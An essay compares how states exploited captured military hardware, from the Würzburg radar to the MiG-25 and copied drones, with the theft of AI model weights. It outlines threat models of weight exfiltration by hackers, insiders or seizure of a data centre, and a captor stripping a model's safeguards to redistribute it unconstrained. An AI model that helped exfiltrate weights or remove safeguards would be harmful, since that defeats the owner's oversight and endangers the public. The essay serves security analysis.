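# What captured military hardware teaches about protecting AI model weights from states

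## What a captor can gain from a machine or a model

States have long studied each other's captured weapons, and the strongest AI models are now valuable enough that governments worry about rivals taking those too. On 6 September 1976, Soviet fighter pilot Viktor Belenko defected by flying his MiG-25 across the Sea of Japan to Hakodate. Western experts welcomed the chance to examine it, but Japan was anxious about its relations with Moscow, so it limited American access and then sent the aircraft home in 30 crates, according to the CIA's *Former Soviet Pilot Viktor Belenko's Military Identity Document*. Work on the aircraft at Hakodate ended on 22 September, according to a declassified American working paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Japan* (1976). The Americans learned about the MiG-25 but did not get to keep it. Someone who copies an AI model's weights, by contrast,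 gets a second model that works exactly as well as the first, while the original stays in place and its owner perhaps notices nothing.

### Weights, training and inference

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, which is set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which the model makes mistakes on examples and an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. Developers do not choose the weights by hand, and researchers still poorly understand how the weights produce the model's behavior.

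Most of the computing goes into pre-training, the stage that gives a model its broad knowledge. Developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, using less computing and a great deal of human labour. Acquiring the resources to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate.

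Inference means running the trained model to get outputs, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip. The computer calculates with the weights but doesn't change them, which costs much less than training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens, which are word fragments and amount to about 750 words. These figures are now old, but they show the difference in scale. At those prices, the money spent on training would have paid to process more than 11 trillion words.

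To use a model's weights, a thief also needs chips for inference, software to run the calculation, and the architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training begins. RAND's researchers did not expect the architecture to delay a thief for long. It contains much less information than the weights, many more employees need to know it, an engineer can memorize it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, one of those researchers, was a little more cautious. He said that a thief cannot always infer the architecture fully and also needs some understanding of machine learning, but he called these "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights.

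Someone who steals one model's weights gets less than a product such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with filters, web access and other software. A captor's supply of chips also limits how widely it can use the model. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could sell access to a stolen model at a competitive price, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. But an intelligence service that wants the model for its own staff needs far fewer chips than a company serving the public.

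### Copying, countering and reading

Capture means that a state takes physical possession of another party's equipment, through combat, accident, seizure or defection. Exploitation is the organised study of that equipment to copy it, counter it or read the information it holds. Reverse engineering is a narrower term for working out an object's design by examining the finished object. Exfiltration is copying data out of a protected system without permission, which can happen without capture.

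Armed forces treat exploitation as routine. A U.S. Army regulation provides for a standing programme that covers foreign commercial items as well as weapons. Its aims, like those of most such work, fall under the three gains in the definition, which differ considerably in what the captor needs to achieve them.

Copying demands the most, at least for hardware, because the captor has to work out the design and then build the machine with its own materials and workers.

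Countering a weapon can take much less than copying it. Under the official definition of technical intelligence in the U.S. Army's *TECHINT Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Technical Intelligence Operations* (2006), specialists study a captured item "until a countermeasure is produced to neutralize the adversary's technological advantage". The definition does not include copying, though the manual adds that the findings also feed into future American weapons. In one of its examples, from the American operation in Somalia in the early 1990s, technical teams reported that a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, which others had misidentified, was far more capable than anyone had thought, and commanders changed their helicopter planning and flight rules. They did not need to build the missile or even know its design in detail.

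A captor can gain by reading the information a machine holds, even if the machine is an ordinary computer that the captor could have bought in a shop. In 2001 an American military aircraft made an emergency landing on China's Hainan Island. The crew tried to destroy computers and disk drives before landing, but the Chinese government is thought to have obtained some secret information anyway, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Anti-tamper technologies seek to keep critical military systems data* (2010).

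The US Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), a directive on protecting weapons against this kind of study, lists countermeasures and "unintended technology transfer" as harms, which correspond to countering and copying, and also lists alteration of the system. Alteration matters far more for model weights than for a wrecked radar, because many of a model's safeguards exist only in its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could strip out those safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained model at scale. Nevo also notes that the owner's monitoring no longer matters once the thief runs the model independently. A captor who copies a model can therefore have a less restrained one than the owner's customers get.

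A captor can therefore copy model weights easily, whereas copying a captured aircraft is hard. As with aircraft, the captor can also learn how to counter what it has taken. It can test its copy of the model in private for as long as it likes, and because the copies are identical, any weaknesses it finds in the model itself will also be in the owner's copy. How much that matters depends on what the owner uses the model for and what other defences surround it.

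A captor gains least from weights by reading them. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture "but not much else", though a model trained on the developer's internal documents may have absorbed some of the company's secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, accept that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The two accounts differ in degree, but both treat algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train and improve models, as separate from weights. That knowledge is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. When the pilot Belenko defected, Western officials likewise wanted to question him as well as examine his aircraft.

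A sufficiently capable model can help with AI research, an ability with no close parallel in captured hardware. Banerjee regards this as one of the better reasons to steal a model that its developer uses internally and has not released. The captor could use the stolen model to help develop its own next one, and so gain research ability even if it learned little from studying the weights.

### Where the comparison with hardware fails

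A captor needs a factory to copy a weapon, and the copy may be worse than the original, whereas a copy of a weights file is identical to the original. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models during inference, describes weights as accumulated investment in "a compact, executable form" that a competitor could reuse at negligible marginal cost. The captor does need all or part of a data centre to run the model, but unlike a production line for a particular aircraft, a data centre can run a different model next year.

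The owner's position also differs, because a state that loses an aircraft has one fewer and notices the loss. GAO's *DOD Needs to Better Support Program Managers' Implementation of Anti-Tamper Protection* (2004), an audit for the US Congress, lists export, theft, loss in combat and damage on routine missions as the ways American weapons become exposed. One programme office estimated that 30 of its systems had gone missing in military operations. An owner who knows of a loss can change tactics or speed up a replacement. Exports are a partial exception, since a lawful buyer may be able to open up the weapon unobserved.

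Exfiltration copies the weights, so the owner still has them and the model goes on answering customers as before. The only evidence may be a trace in a network log. RAND estimated the weights of frontier models (the most capable of their time) at terabytes in size and expected them to grow, which makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a model's normal traffic is largely predictable. But users make an enormous number of legitimate calls to the model every day, and a thief can try to hide among them.

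It is less clear whether stolen weights keep their value longer than captured hardware. Rodriguez raised with Nevo the objection that a newer model will soon overtake the stolen one. Nevo answered that this matters for competition between countries, though even there a theft might be worth years. He said it matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker releases a better one. Banerjee is more sceptical about the market value, arguing that frontier weights add little if open-weight models, which anyone may download, are only a couple of months behind. Both can be right, because the gain from theft is how much better the stolen model is than the best one the captor could have used anyway, and this varies by captor and task.

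An outsider can also imitate a model more closely than a piece of hardware without taking anything. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. The nearest military equivalent is watching an aircraft fly and building something similar. The student can acquire many of the teacher's abilities, but the imitator does not get the teacher's weights. The owner also keeps some control because it can cut off access.

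### Three ways of losing weights

**Capture of a device that runs a model.** An adversary that captures a drone, a vehicle or a portable computer can also capture the model on it, and states have already recovered drones with AI computers on board. This is the closest match to older cases such as the MiG-25 or the German Würzburg radar that the Allies captured in the Second World War. The owner will usually know of the loss, and the captor has a physical object to take apart. The model will usually be small, since weights that run to terabytes do not fit on most portable equipment. But models are running in a growing number of places. *CloakLM* contrasts training, which tends to happen on purpose-built and tightly controlled clusters, with inference, which spreads over rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites.

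**Seizure of a data centre.** The dozens of attack methods in RAND's study range from simple social engineering to military takeover. A state that seized a working data centre might get both the weights and the chips to run them, and perhaps some of the code and the staff. Hainan is the better precedent here, because the crew knew what was about to happen, had a short time to destroy things, and then lost control of whatever was left. Unlike that crew, a company that kept a copy of the weights elsewhere could erase everything on the site and still have its model.

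The precedents for **remote or insider theft** come from espionage. Nevo's main example is the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group planted hidden access in widely used network-management software. About 18,000 organisations installed it, and the attackers picked out more than 200 for closer attention, including the Pentagon. They went undetected for about 14 months, and Nevo said in 2024 that the public still did not fully know what they had copied. Such an attacker may not find current AI companies much harder to enter. In December 2026, security reviews placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

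Insiders need no such skill. Nevo asks listeners to imagine 50 employees who can read the full weights, each of whom the company is 98 per cent sure would never steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one thief. With five such employees, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. The 98 per cent is an illustration that nobody has measured, but the arithmetic shows why security teams want so few people to have that access. Belenko was also an insider, authorised to be in his cockpit, but he had to remove the aircraft to steal it. An employee can copy the weights, leave the originals in place and be back at work the next morning.

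We can learn less than we might hope from the known leaks of capable models. RAND counts one clear case and arguably a second, involving the French company Mistral. In the clear case, Meta's Llama leaked in 2023, apparently because one person who had the weights published them. Meta had been giving the model to nearly anyone who asked and intended to release it openly anyway, so the leak was hardly a test of a guarded system.

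A defence against one of these losses may do nothing about another. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* addresses an adversary who controls the inference server and tries to send the weights out from there. It explicitly assumes that no developer uploads the weights from a laptop and that no thief carries off the machine.

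## How states study captured equipment and learn to counter it

Captured equipment helps an armed force only once someone has worked out what it can do and told the people who face it. British, German and American records describe roughly the same steps. The captor recovers the item, inspects it, takes it apart, tries to get it working and reports to its forces, which then change their tactics or equipment. Ukrainian specialists now follow these steps with Russian drones that have AI computers on board. Captors sometimes have to skip a step, and they can easily lose the chance to test a working item.

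### From recovery to countermeasure

In the 1960s the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, ranked the specific foreign items it wanted to obtain, according to the National Security Archive's *From Captured MiGs to Space “Junk”* (2018), a collection of declassified documents. It sent requests to the CIA and the military services, then assigned each item to one of those services for analysis. Much also depended on luck. In July 1951 American, British and South Korean forces salvaged almost an entire MiG-15, a Soviet-built fighter, after it crashed off North Korea. They quickly shipped it to an Air Force centre in Dayton, Ohio.

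Specialists may have only one example of a captured item, so they have good reason to start with methods that won't damage it. They photograph it, measure it and sometimes X-ray it. German engineers in the Second World War X-rayed the most important valves (electronic tubes used before transistors) of a captured American radar, according to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Meddo Bericht*. They also flew the complete radar in a captured B-24 bomber.

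Taking a machine apart reveals its materials and construction, but the surest way to learn how well it performs is to test it in working order. That may be impossible if the machine is wrecked beyond repair or the host country forbids the test. When a Polish MiG-15 landed in Denmark in the 1950s, the Danish government gave British and American staff five days to examine it in secret and would not let anyone fly it. Analysts are also in short supply. Over two years that decade, the CIA office that collected Soviet goods acquired 1,815 items, and government and private laboratories analysed 922 of them.

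### The Bruneval radar, 1942

British intelligence knew a fair amount about German radar before it had a set to study. In November 1941 a reconnaissance photograph showed a small object near a Freya, a long-range German radar on the French coast. Further photographs showed that it was a dish about 10 feet across, according to Weapons and Warfare's *German Würzburg Radar*. R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's head of scientific intelligence, worked out that Freya sets gave early warning while smaller sets called Würzburg directed searchlights and night fighters. He wanted a Würzburg to examine, and on the night of 27–28 February 1942, 119 British paratroopers dropped near the village of Bruneval and brought most of one back.

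The Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Britain's radar laboratory, examined the parts. In notes published alongside TRE's *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval*, Hans Jucker points out how advanced the receiver was. Its designers had come close to what engineers now call a matched filter, which suits the receiver to the radar's own pulses so that faint echoes stand out as clearly as possible from the noise. They had done this before the war, although the theory first appeared in a classified American report of 1943. Photographs could not have revealed this feature of the design. TRE got some details wrong, apparently because it relied on what prisoners had said.

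The best-known countermeasure was Window, strips of metal foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes. Bombers first dropped it over Hamburg in July 1943, 17 months after the Bruneval raid. MiGFlug's *The Bruneval Raid*, a popular account, says the captured parts contributed directly to the decision to use Window, and mentions a later jammer called Carpet. WW2 Days' *Allied Rewards Likely from Radar Station Raid* says the Allies could test foil sizes and jamming tactics on a real Würzburg.

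That was useful, but the raid's contribution is easy to overstate, because the right length for a strip of Window depends on the radar's wavelength, which a receiver can measure from a distance. Most of the delay in using Window came from British leaders' fear that Germany would copy the idea and use it over Britain, not from laboratory work. Once Window was in use, the Germans modified the Würzburg to reduce its effects. The glossary in the RAF Museum's *Journal 28 Seminar Electronic Warfare* lists this change as "Nuremberg".

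### The Akutan Zero, 1942

The Zero, Japan's carrier fighter, had fought in China for nearly two years before Western air forces met it in late 1941. Intelligence experts had received reports of its performance, but Horodyski writes that they refused to believe Japan could design such an aircraft. Combat had presumably convinced them by mid-1942, but pilots still needed to know the Zero's limits.

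In June 1942 ground fire hit a Zero flown by Tadayoshi Koga during a raid on Dutch Harbor, Alaska. He tried to land on the nearby island of Akutan, but the aircraft flipped over and killed him. An American search party found the wreck about five weeks later. According to the U.S. Navy, a salvage team made three visits before getting it onto a barge on 15 July. *The New Mitsubishi-Nagoya Zero Fighter* (1942), a first report based on the wreck, had appeared in the War Department bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends by 13 August. Mechanics in San Diego had the aircraft ready to fly on 20 September, and Lieutenant Commander Eddie Sanders made 24 test flights over the next month.

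The U.S. Army issued a ten-page summary in December, about six months after the crash, and barred pilots from taking it on combat missions, presumably so that it would not be captured. Ford (2019), in *Never attempt to dog fight the Zero*, reproduces its three rules. Pilots should never attempt to dogfight a Zero, never follow one in a slow climb, and never manoeuvre with one below 300 miles per hour unless directly behind it. The Zero was at its best in slow, turning fights, so American pilots should stay fast.

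Invention & Technology's *Koga's Zero* describes the aircraft as "of inestimable value" to the United States. Historians have doubted the larger claims, especially that it shaped later American fighters, and the dates support their doubts. The Grumman F6F Hellcat, the fighter most often linked to Koga's Zero, first flew on 26 June 1942, while the Zero was still in the marsh. Grumman had already designed the Hellcat by then, though it could have adjusted details afterwards.

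American pilots also had one good tactic against the Zero before anyone had studied a flyable one. John Thach, a Navy squadron commander, had used matchsticks on a table to work out a manoeuvre in which pairs of fighters cross paths to protect each other. He flew it at the Battle of Midway in June 1942, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies*. The tests of a captured Zero probably mattered more to pilots who had not yet met one, because they could now learn a specific speed to stay above without having to discover it in combat.

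### H2S and its magnetron, 1943

H2S was a British radar that let bomber crews see the ground through cloud and darkness. It used the cavity magnetron, a valve that produced powerful pulses at a wavelength of about 9 centimetres, far shorter than most German radars used. Shorter wavelengths give a sharper picture from a small antenna, so the magnetron was one of Britain's most valuable secrets. Flying magnetrons over Germany meant that the British would eventually lose one.

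One alternative was to build H2S around a klystron, a less powerful valve whose loss would matter less. Alan Blumlein, an engineer at EMI, favoured it, according to *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009). EMI had a contract for 50 modified sets, and Blumlein led the design. His team was running comparative tests in a Halifax bomber when it crashed, killing them all. The government cancelled the contract on 15 July 1942 and from then on allowed the magnetron version to fly over the Continent, according to Museo Edelpro, an online museum of electronics.

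The body of a magnetron is a solid block of copper, and British trials found no practical demolition charge that would leave it unrecognisable. In early February 1943 the Germans shot down a Stirling bomber near Rotterdam and recovered the magnetron from its H2S radar. The display was harder to restore, although it was much less secret.

Accounts differ on how much the magnetron surprised the Germans. Bernard Lovell, who worked on H2S, spoke long afterwards with a former engineer at Telefunken, the German radar firm. Lovell recalled in a Web of Stories interview that the engineer said they had known about the magnetron and had not been particularly surprised. The wartime minutes suggest more alarm. Within two weeks the Germans had set up a committee with far-reaching powers, which first met on 22 February. In October one of its members, Professor Esau, urged his colleagues never again to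 fall so far behind in radar without German intelligence noticing. Some engineers may have known about magnetrons, but German intelligence had missed that British bombers were carrying them.

The committee decided to copy H2S and counter it at the same time. Bauer follows both efforts through its minutes.

By 17 March 1943 the engineers had compared the British magnetron with a German sample, which Bauer believes was a copy. By 19 May they had delivered four copies. The first complete radar was running on a bunker in Berlin by 22 June, though it consisted mainly of original British modules. Then production stalled. Magnets and test equipment were scarce, and in September the committee learned that the factory making most of the magnetrons had been destroyed. Telefunken took over production but made no more than five a month. Meanwhile, the engineers redesigned the radar to fit German aircraft,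 making it about half the size, and had built at least nine test sets by February 1944.

The Germans also developed Naxos, a simple receiver that picked up H2S pulses and showed where they came from. The committee heard on 8 April that workers would soon be building three a day by hand, and on 19 May that the German navy had five in operation. Bauer takes this to mean that the navy was testing them. In July a more elaborate receiver, Korfu, measured the wavelengths of British radars during a raid on Berlin. By October a Naxos on Telefunken's test tower could detect the direction of bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away. But in April 1944, 14 months after the crash, the committee had only 30 of the model that Bauer believes was meant for night fighters, and none had reached the forces.

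Jamming was less successful. Siemens produced a jammer within weeks of the capture, but its pulse power was only 4 watts and the Germans probably never used it, according to Museo Edelpro. Another jammer, Roderich, did well in tests in June 1943, but by December the committee had concluded that it was far too weak.

German listening eventually changed British behaviour. In July 1944 a senior RAF signals officer recommended that bombers keep H2S switched off until they were within 40 miles of enemy territory. The Rotterdam wreck was only partly responsible for this change. The Germans also had the remains of a second H2S by mid-March 1943 and a much better preserved one by June, and prisoners had confirmed what it was for.

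### The MiG-25, 1976

Western newspapers had described the MiG-25 as the world's fastest, highest-flying and most powerful fighter, but American intelligence analysts had more exact expectations. The CIA's *Estimating Aircraft Performance* explains how such analysts worked without an aircraft to examine. They estimated thrust from assumptions about the engine, and the weight of each major part from its size, its likely material and the speeds it had to withstand. The DIA had based its aerodynamic estimates for the MiG-25 on photographs of a reconnaissance version in East Germany.

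After Viktor Belenko landed at Hakodate on 6 September, American diplomats spent days pressing for access. Japan's foreign minister was sympathetic but wanted any American role kept out of public view, according to cables in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. One American proposal was to add three civilian experts of Japanese descent to the Japanese team. For nearly two weeks the DIA had to work from what the Japanese passed on. On 19 September an 11-man American team began hands-on inspection, taking metal samples, X-rays and clay impressions while the Japanese dismantled the aircraft.

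The DIA issued its first report on 24 September, 18 days after the landing. It found "no surprising technological advancements". The radar used old-fashioned valves, and there was no evidence that it could pick out aircraft flying low beneath it. Much of the structure was welded steel. The DIA had previously estimated the top speed at high altitude as Mach 2.80 with missiles, close to the 2.83 that Belenko reported. At sea level, it had estimated 540 knots, but Belenko reported 640. The DIA tentatively attributed this error to the steel skin, which is hard to identify in a photograph.

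Nobody flew the aircraft. The Japanese moved it to Hyakuri air base, where the two countries' teams worked around the clock and planned to run an engine on 2 October. According to a status report of 30 September, some aims would not be met because they required detailed testing and laboratory work that nobody planned to do. Belenko had also arrived without the four missiles the aircraft normally carried, and Time's *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976) reported that experts needed the missiles to judge its real military capability.

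*Time* called the MiG-25 "a clinker" in many respects, although its engines impressed the Americans. A DIA working paper had been more measured, finding that the analysis so far generally confirmed earlier American assessments. The two accounts differ mostly because the analysts had been roughly right, while the public and some in Congress had expected a superplane. Robert Carr, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, now argued that the aircraft cast doubt on Pentagon claims about Soviet progress.

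Countermeasures that came out of the study are harder to name. The most useful tactical information may have come from Belenko. According to Air Force reports from October, the MiG-25 could intercept the SR-71, a very fast American reconnaissance aircraft, only from head-on. The reports also include what Soviet instructors had told their pilots about the engines, which nobody could have learned by taking one apart. The Soviet Union later fielded a MiG-25 with a radar that could look down, according to Australian Aviation's *Russia's New Air Power*, so the weakness the Americans had learned about no longer applied to every MiG-25.

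### Is countering faster than copying?

| Equipment | Capture or recovery | Working test | First practical result | Time from loss to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Würzburg radar | 27–28 February 1942 | Foil and jamming trials, date uncertain | Window over Hamburg, July 1943 | 17 months |
| Zero | Crash in June 1942, salvage on 15 July | Fit to fly on 20 September 1942 | Rules for pilots, December 1942 | 6 months |
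| H2S radar | Early February 1943 | Running by 22 June 1943 | Five Naxos receivers with the navy by 19 May 1943 | 3½ months |
| MiG-25 | 6 September 1976 | Engine run planned for 2 October 1976 | First DIA report, 24 September 1976 | 18 days |

The results in the table are not directly comparable, because a report is much easier to produce than a new weapon and Window was ready well before anyone used it. Still, all four captors had something useful within a year and a half, whereas copying a large weapon can take years, as it did when the Soviet Union built the Tu-4, a copy of an American bomber.

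H2S is the best test of the claim, because the same committee tried to copy and counter the same radar with the same industry. The first handmade examples of each appeared within weeks of each other, but production then diverged. By April 1944 the Germans had a series of 1,000 naval Naxos receivers under way, while they were still making copies of the radar in batches of 14 or fewer. A receiver needs no magnetron, and its task is easier than that of the radar, which has to detect faint echoes of its own pulses. Jammers were harder to build than receivers because they had to produce strong signals at the same short wavelength, which German industry found difficult. One later jammer used the copied magnetron itself.

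So countering equipment is faster than copying it when the counter requires less of the enemy's technology. Pilots needed none of the Zero's technology to avoid a slow dogfight with it. Jamming H2S radar took a good deal of the enemy's technology, and the Germans never did it well.

Much of the delay in these cases came from repairs, missing parts and a host government's deadlines. Someone with stolen model weights and the means to run them would face few of these delays, but the analysis would still take time. After the Americans had a Zero fit to fly, more than two months passed before their pilots had written rules for fighting it.

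A state can also develop a countermeasure without a complete example of the weapon. During the Vietnam War, the CIA gave the Pentagon information about the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, and this contributed to countermeasures that reduced American aircraft losses, according to the National Security Archive. The United States did not yet have a complete SA-2 system. Israel captured SA-2 equipment in 1967, and American specialists eventually saw it, but the computer and radar vans were too badly damaged to study. Getting a complete system remained a high priority for the United States.

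## How long it takes to copy a captured weapon

The Soviet Union flew its copy of an American bomber almost 34 months after the original landed on a Soviet runway. The United States took about two years from getting an Iranian drone to using a copy in combat. The gap is small given how much harder the bomber was to build, partly because the Soviet Union pushed harder. Captors can also keep a machine for months before deciding to copy it, and the usual figure of two years for the Soviet bomber leaves out that wait.

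### The Tu-4 bomber

On 29 July 1944 a B-29 Superfortress, the most advanced American bomber, got into trouble on a raid over Manchuria and landed at Vladivostok. The Soviet Union was America's ally against Germany but was still at peace with Japan, so it interned the crew and kept the aircraft. The Soviets later acquired two more flyable B-29s and one wreck. The United States made no concerted effort to get them back, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*.

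Soviet crews began testing the B-29s in January 1945, but Stalin did not order a copy until June, more than ten months after the first landing. He gave Andrei Tupolev's design bureau two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how engineers took one B-29 apart, kept a second on the ground as a reference and went on flying the third. They measured, weighed and photographed each of the thousands of parts, identified its material and redrew it in metric units. Hundreds of factories then had to make the parts.

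Stalin wanted an exact copy, because a change in one part would force changes in others. But Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses, so engineers worked out the strength each part needed and decided whether slightly thicker or thinner Soviet sheet would do. They still kept the bomber within one per cent of its target weight. Plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants also caused problems. The biggest challenge was probably the electronics, above all the system that aimed the guns by remote control, which used analogue computers and many parts that Soviet industry had never made.

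Engines were less of a problem because Soviet factories had spent years building engines under licence from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines. Tupolev could use a Soviet engine that drew on this experience. He also replaced the American machine guns with Soviet cannon. The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. By 1950 Soviet bomber regiments had more than 270 of them, and in October 1951 one dropped an atomic bomb in a test.

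### The K-13 missile

The Sidewinder is an American air-to-air missile that homes in on its target's heat. Taiwanese pilots first fired it in combat on 24 September 1958, against Chinese MiG-17s. Four days later a Sidewinder lodged in a MiG-17 without exploding, and China recovered it, according to MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets*. The missile reached Soviet engineers, whose copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960.

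The Sidewinder was probably one of the easiest advanced weapons to copy. It had only about 24 moving parts, and its modular design made it simple to produce. Soviet engineers already made air-to-air missiles, but these were more complex and had bulkier homing heads. Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024) quotes one of the engineers, Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, who later called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology". He and his colleagues used principles they learned from it in later missiles.

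### Iran's copies of the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone. Iran exhibited what it called a full-size copy in May 2014 and released film of one in flight that November. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed its border from Syria, and Israeli officers said its design came from the RQ-170. If Iran's film is genuine, a copy flew about three years after the capture, and the first use confirmed by another state came a little over three years later.

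The quality of the copies is much less clear. A captor can reproduce a captured aircraft's shape fairly easily, but nobody can judge a radar-absorbing coating or a sensor from film footage. Gulf International Forum's *Iran's Drone Diplomacy* says that reverse engineering American drones improved Iran's own manufacturing, and that American officials acknowledge Iran's rise among the leading drone makers. But that rise reflects Iran's whole drone programme, so it is weak evidence of how much one captured Sentinel contributed.

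### LUCAS, the American copy of the Shahed-136

Iran's Shahed-136 is a small propeller-driven drone that flies to coordinates set before launch and explodes there. Russia has launched thousands of these drones and its own version, the Geran-2, at Ukraine.

Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024. In *How America's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Suddenly Became An "Indispensable" Weapon* (Altman, 2026), he said the United States first obtained a Shahed drone from Ukraine in "early 2024 essentially", and that the question of building something similar reached him in May. He remembered the project needing tens of millions of dollars. That is very little for the Pentagon, but nobody had budgeted for it, so his office had to persuade one part of the department after another, and finally the deputy secretary of defense.

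The Pentagon gave the drone a place in a programme for autonomous weapons that year, when it was still a mock-up and rival systems were more mature, according to *America's Best New Weapon in Iran Is a Drone Inspired by Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried in To Vima. SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, made it under the name LUCAS (Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System), and the public first saw it in mid-2025. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron on 3 December 2025 in *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East*. The squadron first used the drones in combat in the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026, DroneXL reported that day. By Horowitz's dates, that was about two years after the capture and 21 months after the proposal.

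Other reports suggest an earlier capture. Sandboxx says that defence officials spoke of taking a Shahed on the battlefield "several years ago", and EurAsian Times (2026) gives the time as "a few years ago". Techtime's *Israeli Concept, Iranian Drone, American Copy* (2026) reports instead that the Shahed came from the Middle East, that the Pentagon gave it to SpektreWorks to build a practice target for air-defence crews, and that the armed version came later.

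These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Horowitz was answering a question about the first Shahed from Ukraine, so an earlier one could have come from somewhere else. SpektreWorks sells a target drone, the FLM 136, and Parsch (2025), in *SpektreWorks LUCAS*, thinks LUCAS is most likely an armed version of it. If so, the company may have started copying well before the Pentagon wanted a weapon. "A few years ago", said in March 2026, may also have been just a loose way of saying early 2024. Two years is therefore the best figure for the route Horowitz describes, and a minimum for the project as a whole.

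Americans who worked on LUCAS say they improved on the original. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the United States had taken the drones home, "made them better, and fired them right back". Chapple's *Return To Sender?* describes LUCAS as smaller, slower and less destructive than the Shahed, but able to coordinate attacks with other LUCAS drones over a shared network. Its electronics are therefore probably better. By Techtime's figures, the copy also costs more, at about $35,000 against roughly $20,000 for the Iranian drone.

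### Why the intervals vary

| Copy | Capture | First working copy | First use | What the copy lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4, from the B-29 | 29 July 1944 | Flew on 19 May 1947 (34 months) | In service in 1949 | The American engines and guns, which Soviet ones replaced |
| K-13, from the Sidewinder | 28 September 1958 | By 1960 (about 2 years or less) | Limited service in 1960 | Unclear |
| Iranian drones, from the RQ-170 | December 2011 | Iranian film of a flight, November 2014 (3 years) | Shot down by Israel, February 2018 | Unclear, since outsiders have seen little beyond the shape |
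| LUCAS, from the Shahed-136 | Early 2024, possibly earlier | By 2025 (under 2 years) | Combat on 28 February 2026 | The Shahed's size, speed and destructive power |

The Tu-4 first flew 23 months after the decision to copy, and LUCAS reached combat after 21. The time a copy takes depends on how badly the copier wants the weapon as well as how hard it is to make, so these similar figures don't mean that the two were equally difficult. Tupolev had scores of design bureaus helping him, workers who put in 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and Stalin's secret police enforcing the deadline. LUCAS had a small team and a tiny share of the Pentagon's budget.

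A captor who fully understands a part may still lack the materials or machine tools to make it. Tupolev could make do with metric aluminium, but some parts allow no such compromise. In the Cold War the Soviet Union learned from John Walker's spy ring how the United States made very quiet submarine propellers. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the main scholarly study of why copying fails, reports that Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

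Engines may be the most common obstacle to copying aircraft. The Tu-4 might well have missed its deadline if Soviet industry had not already had a suitable engine. China did not have one for the J-11, its version of a Russian fighter that it had been assembling under licence with Russian help. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Russian aircraft. The Shahed, by contrast, uses a small piston engine of a kind that hobbyists can buy online.

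Much of the rest of the Shahed also consists of cheap civilian components, so a copier can replace many parts with ones its own suppliers sell instead of reproducing them. The United States plans to have five manufacturers each building 300 LUCAS drones a month, and Horowitz says modified commercial manufacturing is enough to do this.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and that designs and documents do not fully record. A welder may know by feel when a joint is right, and an engineer may reject a design because something like it failed 20 years ago. Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors as saying that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

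Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The United States produced a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. When it needed more, it had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left. Making Fogbank again took ten years and more than $90 million.

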